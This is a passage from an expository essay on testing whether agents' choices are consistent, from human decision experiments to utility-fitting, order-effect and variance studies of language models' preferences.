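4. The rates at which she makes the three choices therefore add up to at most 2.

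Three rates of 0.6 add up to 1.8, which is below the limit of 2, so they fit an agent whose ranking merely varies. Three rates of 0.9 add up to 2.7 and don't fit. Jim's adviser has three rates of two-thirds, which add up to exactly 2.

His friend Bob has an adviser who picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 30% of the time. These rates add up to 2.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce them. Yet the adviser looks consistent if we count only which place he picks more often in each pair.

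Amos Tversky counted majorities in this way in a 1969 experiment that seemed to show intransitive preferences. He used five gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. In an updated version, the first gamble offers a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00, the second an 8 in 24 chance of $26.60, and so on to the fifth, which offers an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Someone who ignores a difference of 1 in 24 will take the larger prize whenever she compares neighbouring gambles. When she compares the first with the last, the difference in odds may be too large to ignore, and she may take the better odds, so that her preferences form a cycle.

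Tversky selected eight students from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to such cycles. Each student chose 20 times between each pair of gambles, with other gambles in between. Five gambles allow 20 three-way cycles, so each student's choices had to satisfy 20 limits. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of the eight students exceeded at least one limit. But small excesses can arise by chance, and only one student's were statistically significant, though another's were borderline.

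Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened and added two more sets of gambles. Of the 54 records, 23 satisfied every limit and only two violated the limits significantly. Two in 54 is about what chance would produce, but both records came from the same student, who may really have had cyclic preferences. The test was reasonably sensitive, detecting 77% of 1,000 simulated agents whose choice rates broke the limits.

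Other replications have had mixed results. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, note that early ones supported Tversky but more recent research has cast doubt on his evidence. *Risky decision making* lists several later attempts that failed to reproduce his pattern. Animals may differ, since Regenwetter and colleagues found significant violations in four of the 12 birds from a 2001 study by Waite.

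These results remove much of the best-known evidence that people have intransitive preferences, but satisfying the limits is only weak evidence of transitivity. Suppose an agent's preferences form a cycle half the time and the reverse cycle the other half. The preferences are never transitive, but each of the three rates is 0.5, so their total of 1.5 satisfies the limits. Choosing by coin toss would give the same total.

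Exceeding the limits doesn't prove intransitivity either. Bob's adviser might always rank the alumni centre first, the library second and the coffee shop third, but pick the wrong place 30% of the time when choosing between the alumni centre and the coffee shop, and 10% of the time in the other two pairs. It would be odd, though, for him to make the most mistakes when choosing between his favourite place and his least favourite.

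The limits also assume that the agent's ranking doesn't depend on which pair is offered. If Jim had offered the alumni centre and the library only on Mondays, the library and the coffee shop only on Wednesdays, and the other pair only on Fridays, his adviser would have completed the cycle every week, for a total of 3. Experimenters can avoid this by mixing up the order of the pairs. This doesn't work for Maurice, who minds staying home only when the alternative is mountaineering, because the pair itself changes his ranking. Repeating the choice can therefore show whether an agent's tastes might vary over time, but it can't detect a goal that depends on which options are offered.

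### Asking the agent to reconsider

Maurice could explain himself if someone asked him. An evaluator can show an agent that two of her choices conflict and ask whether she wants to change one. The woman who drinks coffee at breakfast and tea after dinner will say she meant to do both. The espresso drinker whose preferences form a cycle may decide she made a mistake.

For a long time the evidence, including Slovic and Tversky's 1974 experiment on the independence axiom, suggested that people stand by their violations of expected utility theory. Researchers mostly concluded that choices like those in the Allais paradox express what people really want.

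Nielsen and Rehbeck revisited the question in 2022 by asking participants about axioms and choices separately. They first described axioms as general rules and paid participants in a way that encouraged them to say truthfully which rules they wanted their decisions to follow. Participants then made choices between lotteries that could violate the rules they had picked. When a choice broke a rule, the experimenters pointed out the conflict and let the participant change the choice, give up the rule, or leave the conflict unresolved. Many participants wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit them.

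People may agree to any rule that sounds reasonable, so the experimenters also offered control rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck report in an appendix that 60% of participants picked all six standard axioms, but more than a third also picked at least one control rule. Only 39% picked all six axioms and no control rules. Participants who scored higher on a measure of understanding were more likely to choose the independence axiom and less likely to choose its control version. Slovic and Tversky thought this should happen with a sound principle.

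The two experiments may have produced different results because they prompted people to reconsider in different ways. Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already committed themselves to a rule when they learned that they had broken it. Some may have changed their choices just to avoid looking inconsistent, and some may have endorsed the rule without foreseeing what it required. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that the few existing studies of this kind all involve some sort of "education" or "preaching".

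How an agent responds when she learns that her choices violate a rule is useful evidence about her goals. Suppose someone makes Allais's choices and an evaluator defends her by saying that she wants to avoid regret. The defence looks much weaker if she promptly changes her mind after learning what the independence axiom requires, and stronger if she keeps her choices and mentions regret without prompting. But people can stand by real errors, as some participants in Wason's selection task did, so an agent's refusal to revise a choice doesn't show that she had a good reason for it.

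### Removing the risk

People tend to pay more than $2.50 for a 10% chance of $25 but less than $22.50 for a 90% chance. With losses, their attitude to risk reverses, and they pay more than the average loss to avoid an unlikely loss but less than the average loss to avoid a likely one. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) explains this by supposing that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The theory also includes loss aversion, which means that losses affect people more than equal gains. On this account, an evaluator who assumes that people maximize their average winnings has left out how they feel about risk.

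Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this explanation by removing the risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money, with, for example, $25 in 90 of them and nothing in the other 10. The lottery paid a participant the contents of one box opened at random. What Oprea called its "mirror" paid her the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which here is $22.50 for certain. Someone who dislikes risk has a reason to value the lottery at less than $22.50, but nobody who wants money has a reason to value the mirror at less.

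Participants valued both the lotteries and the mirrors by choosing between the boxes and a series of sure payments that rose in one-dollar steps. In the main experiment, 184 participants each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, and a random draw decided which set came first.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Strength of the gains-and-losses pattern in mirrors, compared with lotteries | 97% |
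| Strength of loss aversion in mirrors, compared with lotteries | 80% |
| Correlation between a person's deviations in mirrors and in lotteries, in the direction prospect theory predicts | .62 |
| People who showed the patterns in mirrors | 82% |
| People who showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors | 14% |

Loss aversion is an especially striking case because participants can show it even when they can't lose money. Suppose that 50 boxes each contain a gain of $14 and 50 a loss of $10. The mirror pays $2 for certain, but a participant who insists on a gain at least one and a half times the loss will turn it down.

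Oprea concluded that the patterns largely come from the difficulty of working out what a complicated object is worth. This could happen if, for example, people who are unsure of the value move their answer towards the middle of the range. Someone who moves halfway to the midpoint between $0 and $25 will value an object worth $2.50 at $7.50 and one worth $22.50 at $17.50. She will then seem to love risk when the chance of winning is small and to dislike it when the chance is large, whether or not there is any risk.

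Inattentive participants would produce the same pattern, because random answers also average near the middle. This is the main objection in Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues' *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* (2025), which attributes the pattern to a confusing experiment. Before the valuations, participants answered multiple-choice questions about how lotteries and mirrors pay, and 75% made at least one error. Among the remaining 25%, the median participant valued mirrors correctly but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

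Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments by other researchers. He compares the design to studying how much a brick slows runners by adding it to an already heavy backpack. In *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, Sohn (2025) argues that the method of eliciting values for mirrors fails a test of whether it gives people suitable incentives.

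In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the questions were meant to teach participants how the boxes worked, and that errors fell sharply as they received feedback. He also argues that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, the *average* valuation of mirrors still departed from the correct one in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three-quarters of these participants' deviations from the correct valuation went in that direction, for both mirrors and lotteries.

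Both summaries of this group are accurate. The typical participant who understood the questions valued mirrors correctly, while a substantial minority did not. But we can't tell what caused the minority's errors from their direction, because careless answers would tend to be wrong in the same direction. Oprea puts more weight on the correlation between people's deviations in mirrors and in lotteries, which remained strong in this group. Carelessness could explain that too, since someone who is careless in one task will probably be careless in the other.

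A choice between two options avoids this difficulty. If people choose at random between $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25, half will pick each option, which isn't the pattern prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn cites an experiment of this kind by George Wu, one of his co-authors, in which people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones but treated the corresponding mirrors alike. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly the same simple choices between mirrors as between lotteries. Until researchers explain why these results differ, it remains unclear how much of the behaviour in ordinary lottery experiments comes from complexity.

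The mirrors show that an evaluator can't safely treat a stated value as a direct measure of someone's attitude to risk. In Oprea's data, changing how people were asked for values altered their answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. Even if complexity explains the pattern, people aren't necessarily being foolish. Oprea calls a valuation a mistake if it doesn't fit the person's own ranking of the options, but he allows that such mistakes may be optimal given the effort needed to work out a better answer.

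### Raising the stakes

If people make errors because careful thought isn't worth the effort, they should make fewer when a correct answer pays more. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford very large rewards. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus. The experimenters then offered a bonus for two questions of another kind, randomly assigning each student either $1.30, a normal payment for such experiments, or $130, more than the median student's monthly income.

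The students worked on four kinds of problem. Two of these came in an abstract version and a more familiar one.

| Problem | Correct answers, all payment levels combined |
|---|---|
| Estimate the chance of an illness after a positive test, from percentages | 11% |
| The same kind of problem, with counts of people and a diagram | 26% |
| Wason's selection task, with numbers and colours | 14% |
| Wason's selection task, with drinks and ages in a bar | 57% |
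| Questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as the price of the bat and ball | 39% |

The fourth problem measured anchoring. Each student derived a number from her phone number and year of birth, said whether an unrelated quantity was larger or smaller than that number, and then estimated the quantity. The correlations between the numbers and the estimates ranged from .38 to .60.

Students with the larger bonus spent about 40% longer on the questions, so the money evidently mattered to them. But their performance showed a statistically significant improvement only on the questions with a tempting wrong answer, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Across the tasks, 40% to 90% of answers were still wrong at the highest stakes. The samples were large enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Before seeing the results, 68 economists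 and Harvard students had predicted that performance would improve by 25% on average from no bonus to the normal one, and by another 25% from the normal bonus to the large one.

These results are strong evidence against the view that low motivation causes the errors. They fit a version of resource rationality in which the students couldn't carry out a better strategy even if they wanted to. Enke and colleagues suggest that many students lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and that more time wouldn't have helped them find it. The bat-and-ball problem may be different because anyone who checks the tempting answer of ten cents can see that it is wrong. If the ball costs ten cents and the bat costs a dollar more, together they cost $1.20 instead of $1.10.

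The anchoring result seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which people adjusted further from an anchor when errors were penalised more heavily. Part of the difference may be due to how Enke and colleagues paid their students. A student earned the bonus only if her answer was within two of the right number. If she had little idea how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, improving a bad estimate slightly would hardly have raised her chance of earning the bonus.

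A large reward also can't correct a misunderstanding that the student doesn't know she has. If she thinks the selection task asks which cards would fit the rule, she will look for those cards more carefully when $130 depends on it. Students reported almost the same confidence in their answers at every level of payment, as one would expect if many didn't know they were going wrong. Errors that persist despite large rewards are therefore much stronger evidence against laziness than against a different reading of the question.

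### Inferring how far an agent thinks

An evaluator can try to estimate how much thinking the agent does, instead of changing the reward for thinking. Such an estimate can explain why a chess player who looks only two moves ahead handles some positions perfectly and reliably goes wrong in others, which the usual assumption of random slips can't explain.

The MIT News article *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior of humans* describes a method for inferring such limits, developed by Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas. They run a problem-solving algorithm, such as a chess program, and record which action it favours at each stage of its calculation. They then look for the stage that best matches what the person did. This stage provides an estimate of the person's latent inference budget, the unobserved amount of planning they do before acting.

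In an invented example, a player faces three positions with three plausible moves in each. The table shows which move a chess program rates highest after looking one, two or three moves ahead.

| Position | One move ahead | Two moves ahead | Three moves ahead | What she plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Take the pawn | Castle | Castle | Castle |
| Second | Move the knight | Move the knight | Retreat the queen | Move the knight |
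| Third | Give check | Trade rooks | Push the pawn | Trade rooks |

Looking two moves ahead explains all three of her moves, while each of the other depths explains only one. Suppose a player makes the move favoured at her depth 80% of the time and each of the other two moves 10% of the time. The probability of these three moves is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 if she looks two moves ahead, and 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 for each of the other depths. An evaluator who first considered the three depths equally likely should now be 97% confident that she looks two moves ahead. He can also predict which mistakes she will make next, which he couldn't do if he treated her errors as random.

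Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: inferring where people were going from their earlier routes, inferring what a speaker meant, and predicting later moves in human chess games. According to MIT News, it matched or outperformed a popular alternative in each. The estimated budgets also made sense, since stronger chess players planned for longer, and harder problems required more planning. This is a useful check because a budget could help the model fit the moves without being related to skill.

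The method still depends on assumptions about the person's goals and how she thinks. In chess, the researchers can reasonably assume that both players want to win and that the early stages of a chess program's calculation resemble a hurried person's thinking. But if a father deliberately plays badly to let his daughter win, researchers using the method may conclude that he can't see more than one move ahead.

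Memory can limit an agent as much as planning time. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, give the example of someone who looks for a misplaced phone in several seemingly irrelevant places. She may be searching sensibly given what she remembers, but have forgotten where she last used it. They model such a person as an agent whose memories decay, who forms beliefs from whatever memories remain, and who chooses the best action given those beliefs. An observer who watches her can estimate how quickly she forgets:

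1. He considers several possible rates of forgetting.
2. For each rate, he simulates many versions of what she might remember now.
3. From each version, he works out what she would believe and how likely she would then be to take each action.
4. When he sees what she does, he gives more weight to the rates and memories that made her action likely, and repeats the process.

Zhu and colleagues tested this in a simulated T-shaped maze. The agent sees an object in a room at the bottom of the T and must remember it, because the object determines which arm is correct. Suppose that an agent with a good memory picks the wrong arm 10% of the time and a forgetful one 50% of the time. If the observer initially thinks the two equally likely, seeing one wrong turn raises the odds that the agent is forgetful to five to one. In the simulations, the method accurately recovered the agents' memory limits from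 fewer than 100 steps. An assistant program could use such estimates to decide whether to give someone a small reminder or tell her directly what to do.

So far, however, the evidence comes from simulated agents that forget in the way the observer assumes. The observer also knows the maze and the agent's goal, and has to estimate only how much the agent forgets. The simulations show that the calculation works when the model is right, but they don't show that people forget in this way. An agent that liked the other arm better would look forgetful to this observer. The observer could distinguish the two by showing the agent the object again just before it turns, because only a forgetful agent would then go the right way.

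### Predicting choices the model has not seen

With enough distinctions and limits, an evaluator can make a model fit any record of past choices. A model that gives the coffee drinker a separate preference for every date in June fits all her choices that month but can't predict her choices in July. A model in which she wants coffee in the morning and tea at night fits June just as well and also predicts July. Evaluators can therefore test a finer model by fitting it to some of an agent's choices and using it to predict the rest. Jacob and colleagues' chess experiment did this by using a player's earlier moves to predict later ones.

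If adding a distinction or a limit improves these predictions, it has probably captured a real regularity in the agent's behaviour, but that may be a regularity in her mistakes. An evaluator who knows that a gambler commits the gambler's fallacy can predict her bets very well, even though the gambler is wrong about the coin. Similarly, he may correctly predict that a chess player will lose her queen because she looks only two moves ahead. To defend the way she played, he would need to show that looking further was beyond her or would have taken too much time.

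Prediction also can't reveal what an agent wants when different goals lead to the same behaviour. The tempted fruit lover and the satisfied eater will both eat the next cake left on the table, so the dieter's friend can't tell which of them she is by watching her eat it.

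## Testing language models for consistent choices

Unlike the dieter's friend, who sees each meal once, someone testing a language model can ask it the same question a thousand times, changing one word between trials, in fresh conversations with no memory of earlier ones. Researchers have used such tests to check whether models' choices fit a consistent set of preferences, and they disagree about the answer. Part of the disagreement is about what an evaluator may leave out when describing a choice, such as the order of the options or the character the model is prompted to play.

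### From answers to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and receiving a horse, and told them to reply only "A" or "B" to show which they preferred. A model's replies vary by chance, so they repeated each prompt ten times. They also asked again with the two outcomes in reverse order. For each pair, they then calculated the percentage of replies that favored one outcome over the other.

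They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the percentages. In the method they used, the utility of each outcome is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Suppose every variance is 0.5, and the means are 0.2 for the kayak, 0.8 for the horse and 1.4 for an apartment in New York. The model should then pick the horse over the kayak and the apartment over the horse 73% of the time each, and the apartment over the kayak 88% of the time. If it instead picked the kayak over the apartment more than half the time, no means and variances would fit all three results.

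The more capable a model was, as measured by a test of general knowledge, the better fitted utilities matched its choices. In the largest models, preferences among three sampled outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for choices made by coin toss. More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of the prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as language models grow. They tested only models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B.

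Researchers can also use fitted utilities to infer trade-offs they never asked the model about. Mazeika and colleagues described the utility of saving *N* lives in a country as *a* ln *N* + *b*, and inferred that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is exp(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference in *b* between them. When *a* is 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of about ten to one and a difference of 0.8 gives about five to one, so a modest error in the utilities can change the rate greatly.

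How the options are described also matters here. The prompt asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, so a model that infers different background facts from the two statements may be comparing more than lives. Sen's visitor similarly learned something about her host when he offered her cocaine.

### The order of the options

Suppose a model picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. The average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for A. A model that picks A 60% of the time in either position has the same average, but its choices don't depend on the order.

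Log-odds separate the two influences. The log-odds of a choice are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's.

1. When A comes first, its log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.
2. When A comes second, they are ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41.
3. The preference for A is the midpoint, (1.39 − 0.41)/2 = 0.49.
4. The position effect is half the distance between them, (1.39 + 0.41)/2 = 0.90.

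Appearing first therefore affects the choice almost twice as much as being option A does. An evaluator who only averages across the two positions has a coarse-grained model, because it doesn't distinguish A in first place from A in second place.

The finer model has two adjustable numbers, so it can fit any two percentages, and the evaluator should test it on other pairs. Moving an option from second place to first multiplies its odds of being picked by six, from 2:3 to 4:1. Suppose the language model picks C over D 90% of the time when C comes first, or odds of 9:1. If the position effect is the same for every pair, the odds should fall to 1.5:1 when C comes second, and the language model should pick C 60% of the time. Accurate predictions wouldn't justify the choices, because an option's position, like the colour of the coffee drinker's mug, is no reason to prefer it.

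A constant position effect changes choices mostly when the model has little preference between the options. An effect of 0.90 changes the choice rate from 29% to 71% when the model is otherwise indifferent, but only from 96% to 99% when its preference is 4. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), whose test models include Qwen 3 (8B and 14B) and Gemma 4 31B, also finds that position bias mainly affects choices between options of similar utility.

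Mazeika and colleagues interpret a language model as indifferent between two options when it picks the same letter regardless of their order. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. In both orders, it took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. The researchers suggest that a model that has to choose, but has no preference, settles on a fixed letter. As evidence, they show that utilities predict new choices better when they are estimated from choices averaged over the two orders.

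The averaging result supports leaving position out of the fitted utilities, but it doesn't show that "A" is a way of expressing indifference. A simple bias towards the first option would also change the answer only when the options were close in value, and averaging would cancel it equally well. An evaluator could try to distinguish these explanations by adding "no preference" as a third answer. A model that uses "A" to express indifference should switch to the new answer for the $3,000 question.

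How often the order of the options decides a model's choice varies widely between models and tasks. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which models chose between texts. Order decided the choice on 8% to 84% of items across runs, with a median of 40%. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions it had written, order decided its choice on 72% of items. It chose its own text 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time on items where it made the same choice in both orders. The raw average made a strong preference look mild, although the items with consistent choices may be those where one text was clearly better.

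Order has little effect in other tasks. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models chose songs from a randomly ordered list, and most chose from each position about equally often. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured songs near the top. An evaluator therefore can't apply a correction for order from one experiment to another.

### Making one option better

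A utility function may fit a fixed list of choices and still fail on slightly different ones. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, took outcomes from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. The resulting seven-step "ladder" might run, for example, from a poor generator to an excellent one. They kept the 100 ladders that passed their checks, which required, among other things, that GPT-5.5 put all seven steps in the intended order.

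Ajayi and colleagues then paired each step with the same 30 statements from other categories and ran 20 trials per pair, half in each order. If a model picks an average generator over a holiday, it should also pick an excellent generator over that holiday. They therefore plotted how often the model chose each of the seven steps over a given statement, and counted the curve as consistent only if it never fell. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produced 3,000 curves. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant trend across the steps.

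| Model | Never falls, without reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Clear trend, without reasoning | Clear trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
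| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 60.0% | not tested | 81.5% | not tested |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | not tested | 83.6% | not tested |
| Mistral Small | not tested | 59.8% | not tested | 84.0% |
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | not tested | 87.4% | not tested |

On average, only 59.5% of the curves never fell. Yet when the models compared the steps of a ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. Such choices can form a cycle, as when a model prefers the excellent generator to the average one, the average one to the holiday, and the holiday to the excellent generator. Larger models didn't reliably do better, since GPT-5.4 mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, but GLM-4.5 hybrid did worse with it.

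Order effects can't explain the dips by themselves. If the effect of position were the same at every step, the win rate would never fall in either order as the generator improved, so the average of the two orders wouldn't fall either. A dip means that the model became less likely to choose the better version even with the order held fixed. One possible cause is that the wording differs at each step and the model responds to something in it besides quality. Ajayi and colleagues also acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be too alike for a model to tell apart.

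The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples from a varied list, in which most outcomes are probably far apart in utility. The steps of a ladder are close together, so small disturbances are more likely to reverse a choice. The ladder test is also strict, because a curve fails if it falls at any of six steps. If falls were independent and equally likely at each step, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of steps had no fall. The choices in both studies look mostly orderly, with reversals between similar options.

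A model can also pass the strict test easily by choosing the same side at every step, because a flat curve never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed most often, but it had the smallest share of curves with a clear trend, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat. The GLM-4.5 base model passed least often, although 87.4% of its curves had a clear trend. In all six models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a clear trend. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from models that never switch sides. Never switching can be sensible, since most people would save a child rather than receive any generator.

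Ajayi and colleagues also compared subjects and found that, with reasoning, 47% of Opus 4.6's curves about religion passed, compared with 100% of those about life and species. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. That may be right, but the final set has only one ladder about religion and four about life and species, so the gap could easily reflect the wording of a few sentences.

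### Scoring choices without an answer key

An evaluator can see that two of a language model's answers conflict without knowing the right answer. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes scoring models on such conflicts and training them by penalizing conflicts. He draws on representation theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. If a model's answers satisfy every condition in such a theorem, no further test of the same answers can show that the model violates that standard of rationality. Andrews proposes three scores but reports no results of his own.

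The first test concerns probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. A bettor can sell it a ticket on each outcome, with a stake of 50 cents per ticket, which is the amount a winning ticket pays. He collects 35 cents and 25 cents, pays out 50 cents whatever the weather, and keeps 10 cents. The score is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked, which here is 0.1. It would be zero if the two probabilities added up to one.

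The second score applies Afriat's work on consumer choice. A model receives $10 to spend on apples and oranges at two sets of prices.

| | Apple | Orange | What the model buys | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shop | $1 | $2 | 2 apples and 4 oranges | $8 |
| Second shop | $2 | $1 | 4 apples and 2 oranges | $8 |

In each shop, the model could have bought the other basket and had $2 left over. If it wants more fruit rather than less, no single utility function explains both purchases. The evaluator shrinks the budgets until the conflict disappears, in this case at 80% of their original size. The model's efficiency is therefore 0.8 and its penalty is 0.2. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's average efficiency was above 0.997, but he notes that the experiment used only two goods and relatively few budgets. More goods and budgets would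 give a model more opportunities to contradict itself.

The third score tests beliefs and utilities together. A model divides money among assets that each pay out in a different state of the world, and the evaluator checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money could explain all of its portfolios. Andrews found no tests of this kind on language models. He adds that the standard may be too narrow, since anyone who chose as Ellsberg did would fail it.

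These scores still depend on the evaluator's description of the options. Andrews wants conflicts between different phrasings of the same problem to count against a model. That is reasonable for a bet, because the wording doesn't change the payoff, but the evaluator has to make sure the phrasings mean the same thing. A perfect score also isn't evidence of good values, because, as Andrews stresses, a model could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and goals.

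### What counts as one agent

When a person contradicts herself, the conflicting answers come from one agent. This is less clear for a language model, because the same trained weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can produce millions of separate conversations. An evaluator who collects answers from many of these conversations has to decide which answers belong to the same agent.

| What counts as the agent | What the evaluator holds fixed | What counts as an inconsistency |
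|---|---|---|
| A single run | One conversation | Conflicting choices within that conversation |
| A prompt | The wording, the order and any assigned role | Different choices when the same prompt runs again |
| A persona | The character that the model plays | Conflicting choices by the same character |
| The trained weights | Only the weights | Any conflict, including one between characters |

How consistent a model looks can depend heavily on whether the evaluator treats its weights or the character it is playing as the agent. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. Pooling the answers of Sanders and Trump would make the weights look inconsistent, although each character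 might have a stable ranking.

A model's pooled answers can form a cycle even when none of the characters it plays has cyclic preferences. Suppose a prompt doesn't specify a role, and the model answers as each of three characters a third of the time. If the characters' rankings match those of Jim's adviser on her three teaching days, the pooled answers will form the same cycle that puzzled Jim.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers some evidence that a single ranking is too coarse. It tests a range of open-weight models on comparisons of city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. Even with controls for order, wording and labels, several rankings predict a model's choices better than one does. This doesn't show that the model contains several characters, because a single agent unsure about half-lives might also rank them differently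 from one occasion to the next.

Andrews recommends assigning one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that batch, because the axioms describe a single agent. But a fixed role doesn't guarantee consistency. He cites work by Wen (2025) in which giving models roles such as "biotechnology expert" made their purchases substantially less consistent.

The evaluator also cannot avoid the problem by defining agents as narrowly as possible. If every run is a separate agent that answers only one question, no agent can contradict itself, and the test is as uninformative as it was for Herb's stocks.

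Evaluators can decide which of a model's outputs to test together for consistency by considering who an inconsistency would harm. If a company lets a model trade from one account, contradictory trades in separate runs lose the company's money, even if no run had access to the others, so it makes sense to test those runs together. If a novelist asks a model to write dialogue for two characters who disagree, the disagreement harms no one and isn't an error.

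### Errors that vary between runs

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of this on language models. They ran a fixed model at least 30 times on each question and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

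error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. In a simple case, a question has two possible answers, and each run scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Runs with the right answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
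| Half | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Nine in ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a related measure that compares probabilities, but squared errors gave similar results. In summer 2025, they tested the then-recent models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about the model's own safety.

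Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding is that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, that share fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

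They take these results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, averaging repeated attempts should help. When they averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. In the last row of the table, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.02. But a system that acts in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

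The link with reasoning length is hard to interpret, because difficult questions take longer and may also have more tempting wrong answers. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer runs, although they were about equally accurate. This comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but the longer runs could still vary more because of the question itself, if a short argument can support only one answer to it and a long argument can support several.

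Critics object more fundamentally that variance between runs doesn't necessarily mean an agent is incoherent. In the two-answer example, error-incoherence always equals the share of right answers, so the model that is right nine times in ten scores as the most incoherent, while a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores zero. The measure describes the make-up of the errors, and it can rise while errors become rarer. A conference abstract for *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the name "incoherence", and the later name "error-incoherence" is less likely to mislead.

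An agent with one steady goal can also vary in its choices. The agent that drew a single sample before each bet had accurate beliefs and always wanted to win, but it picked the worse option 30% of the time. By this measure, 70% of its error is variance. In rock-paper-scissors, a good player varies her moves on purpose so that her opponent can't predict them. The questions that Hägele and colleagues used had a right answer and gave a model no reason to randomize, but predictions about AI systems that face opponents should take deliberate variation into account.

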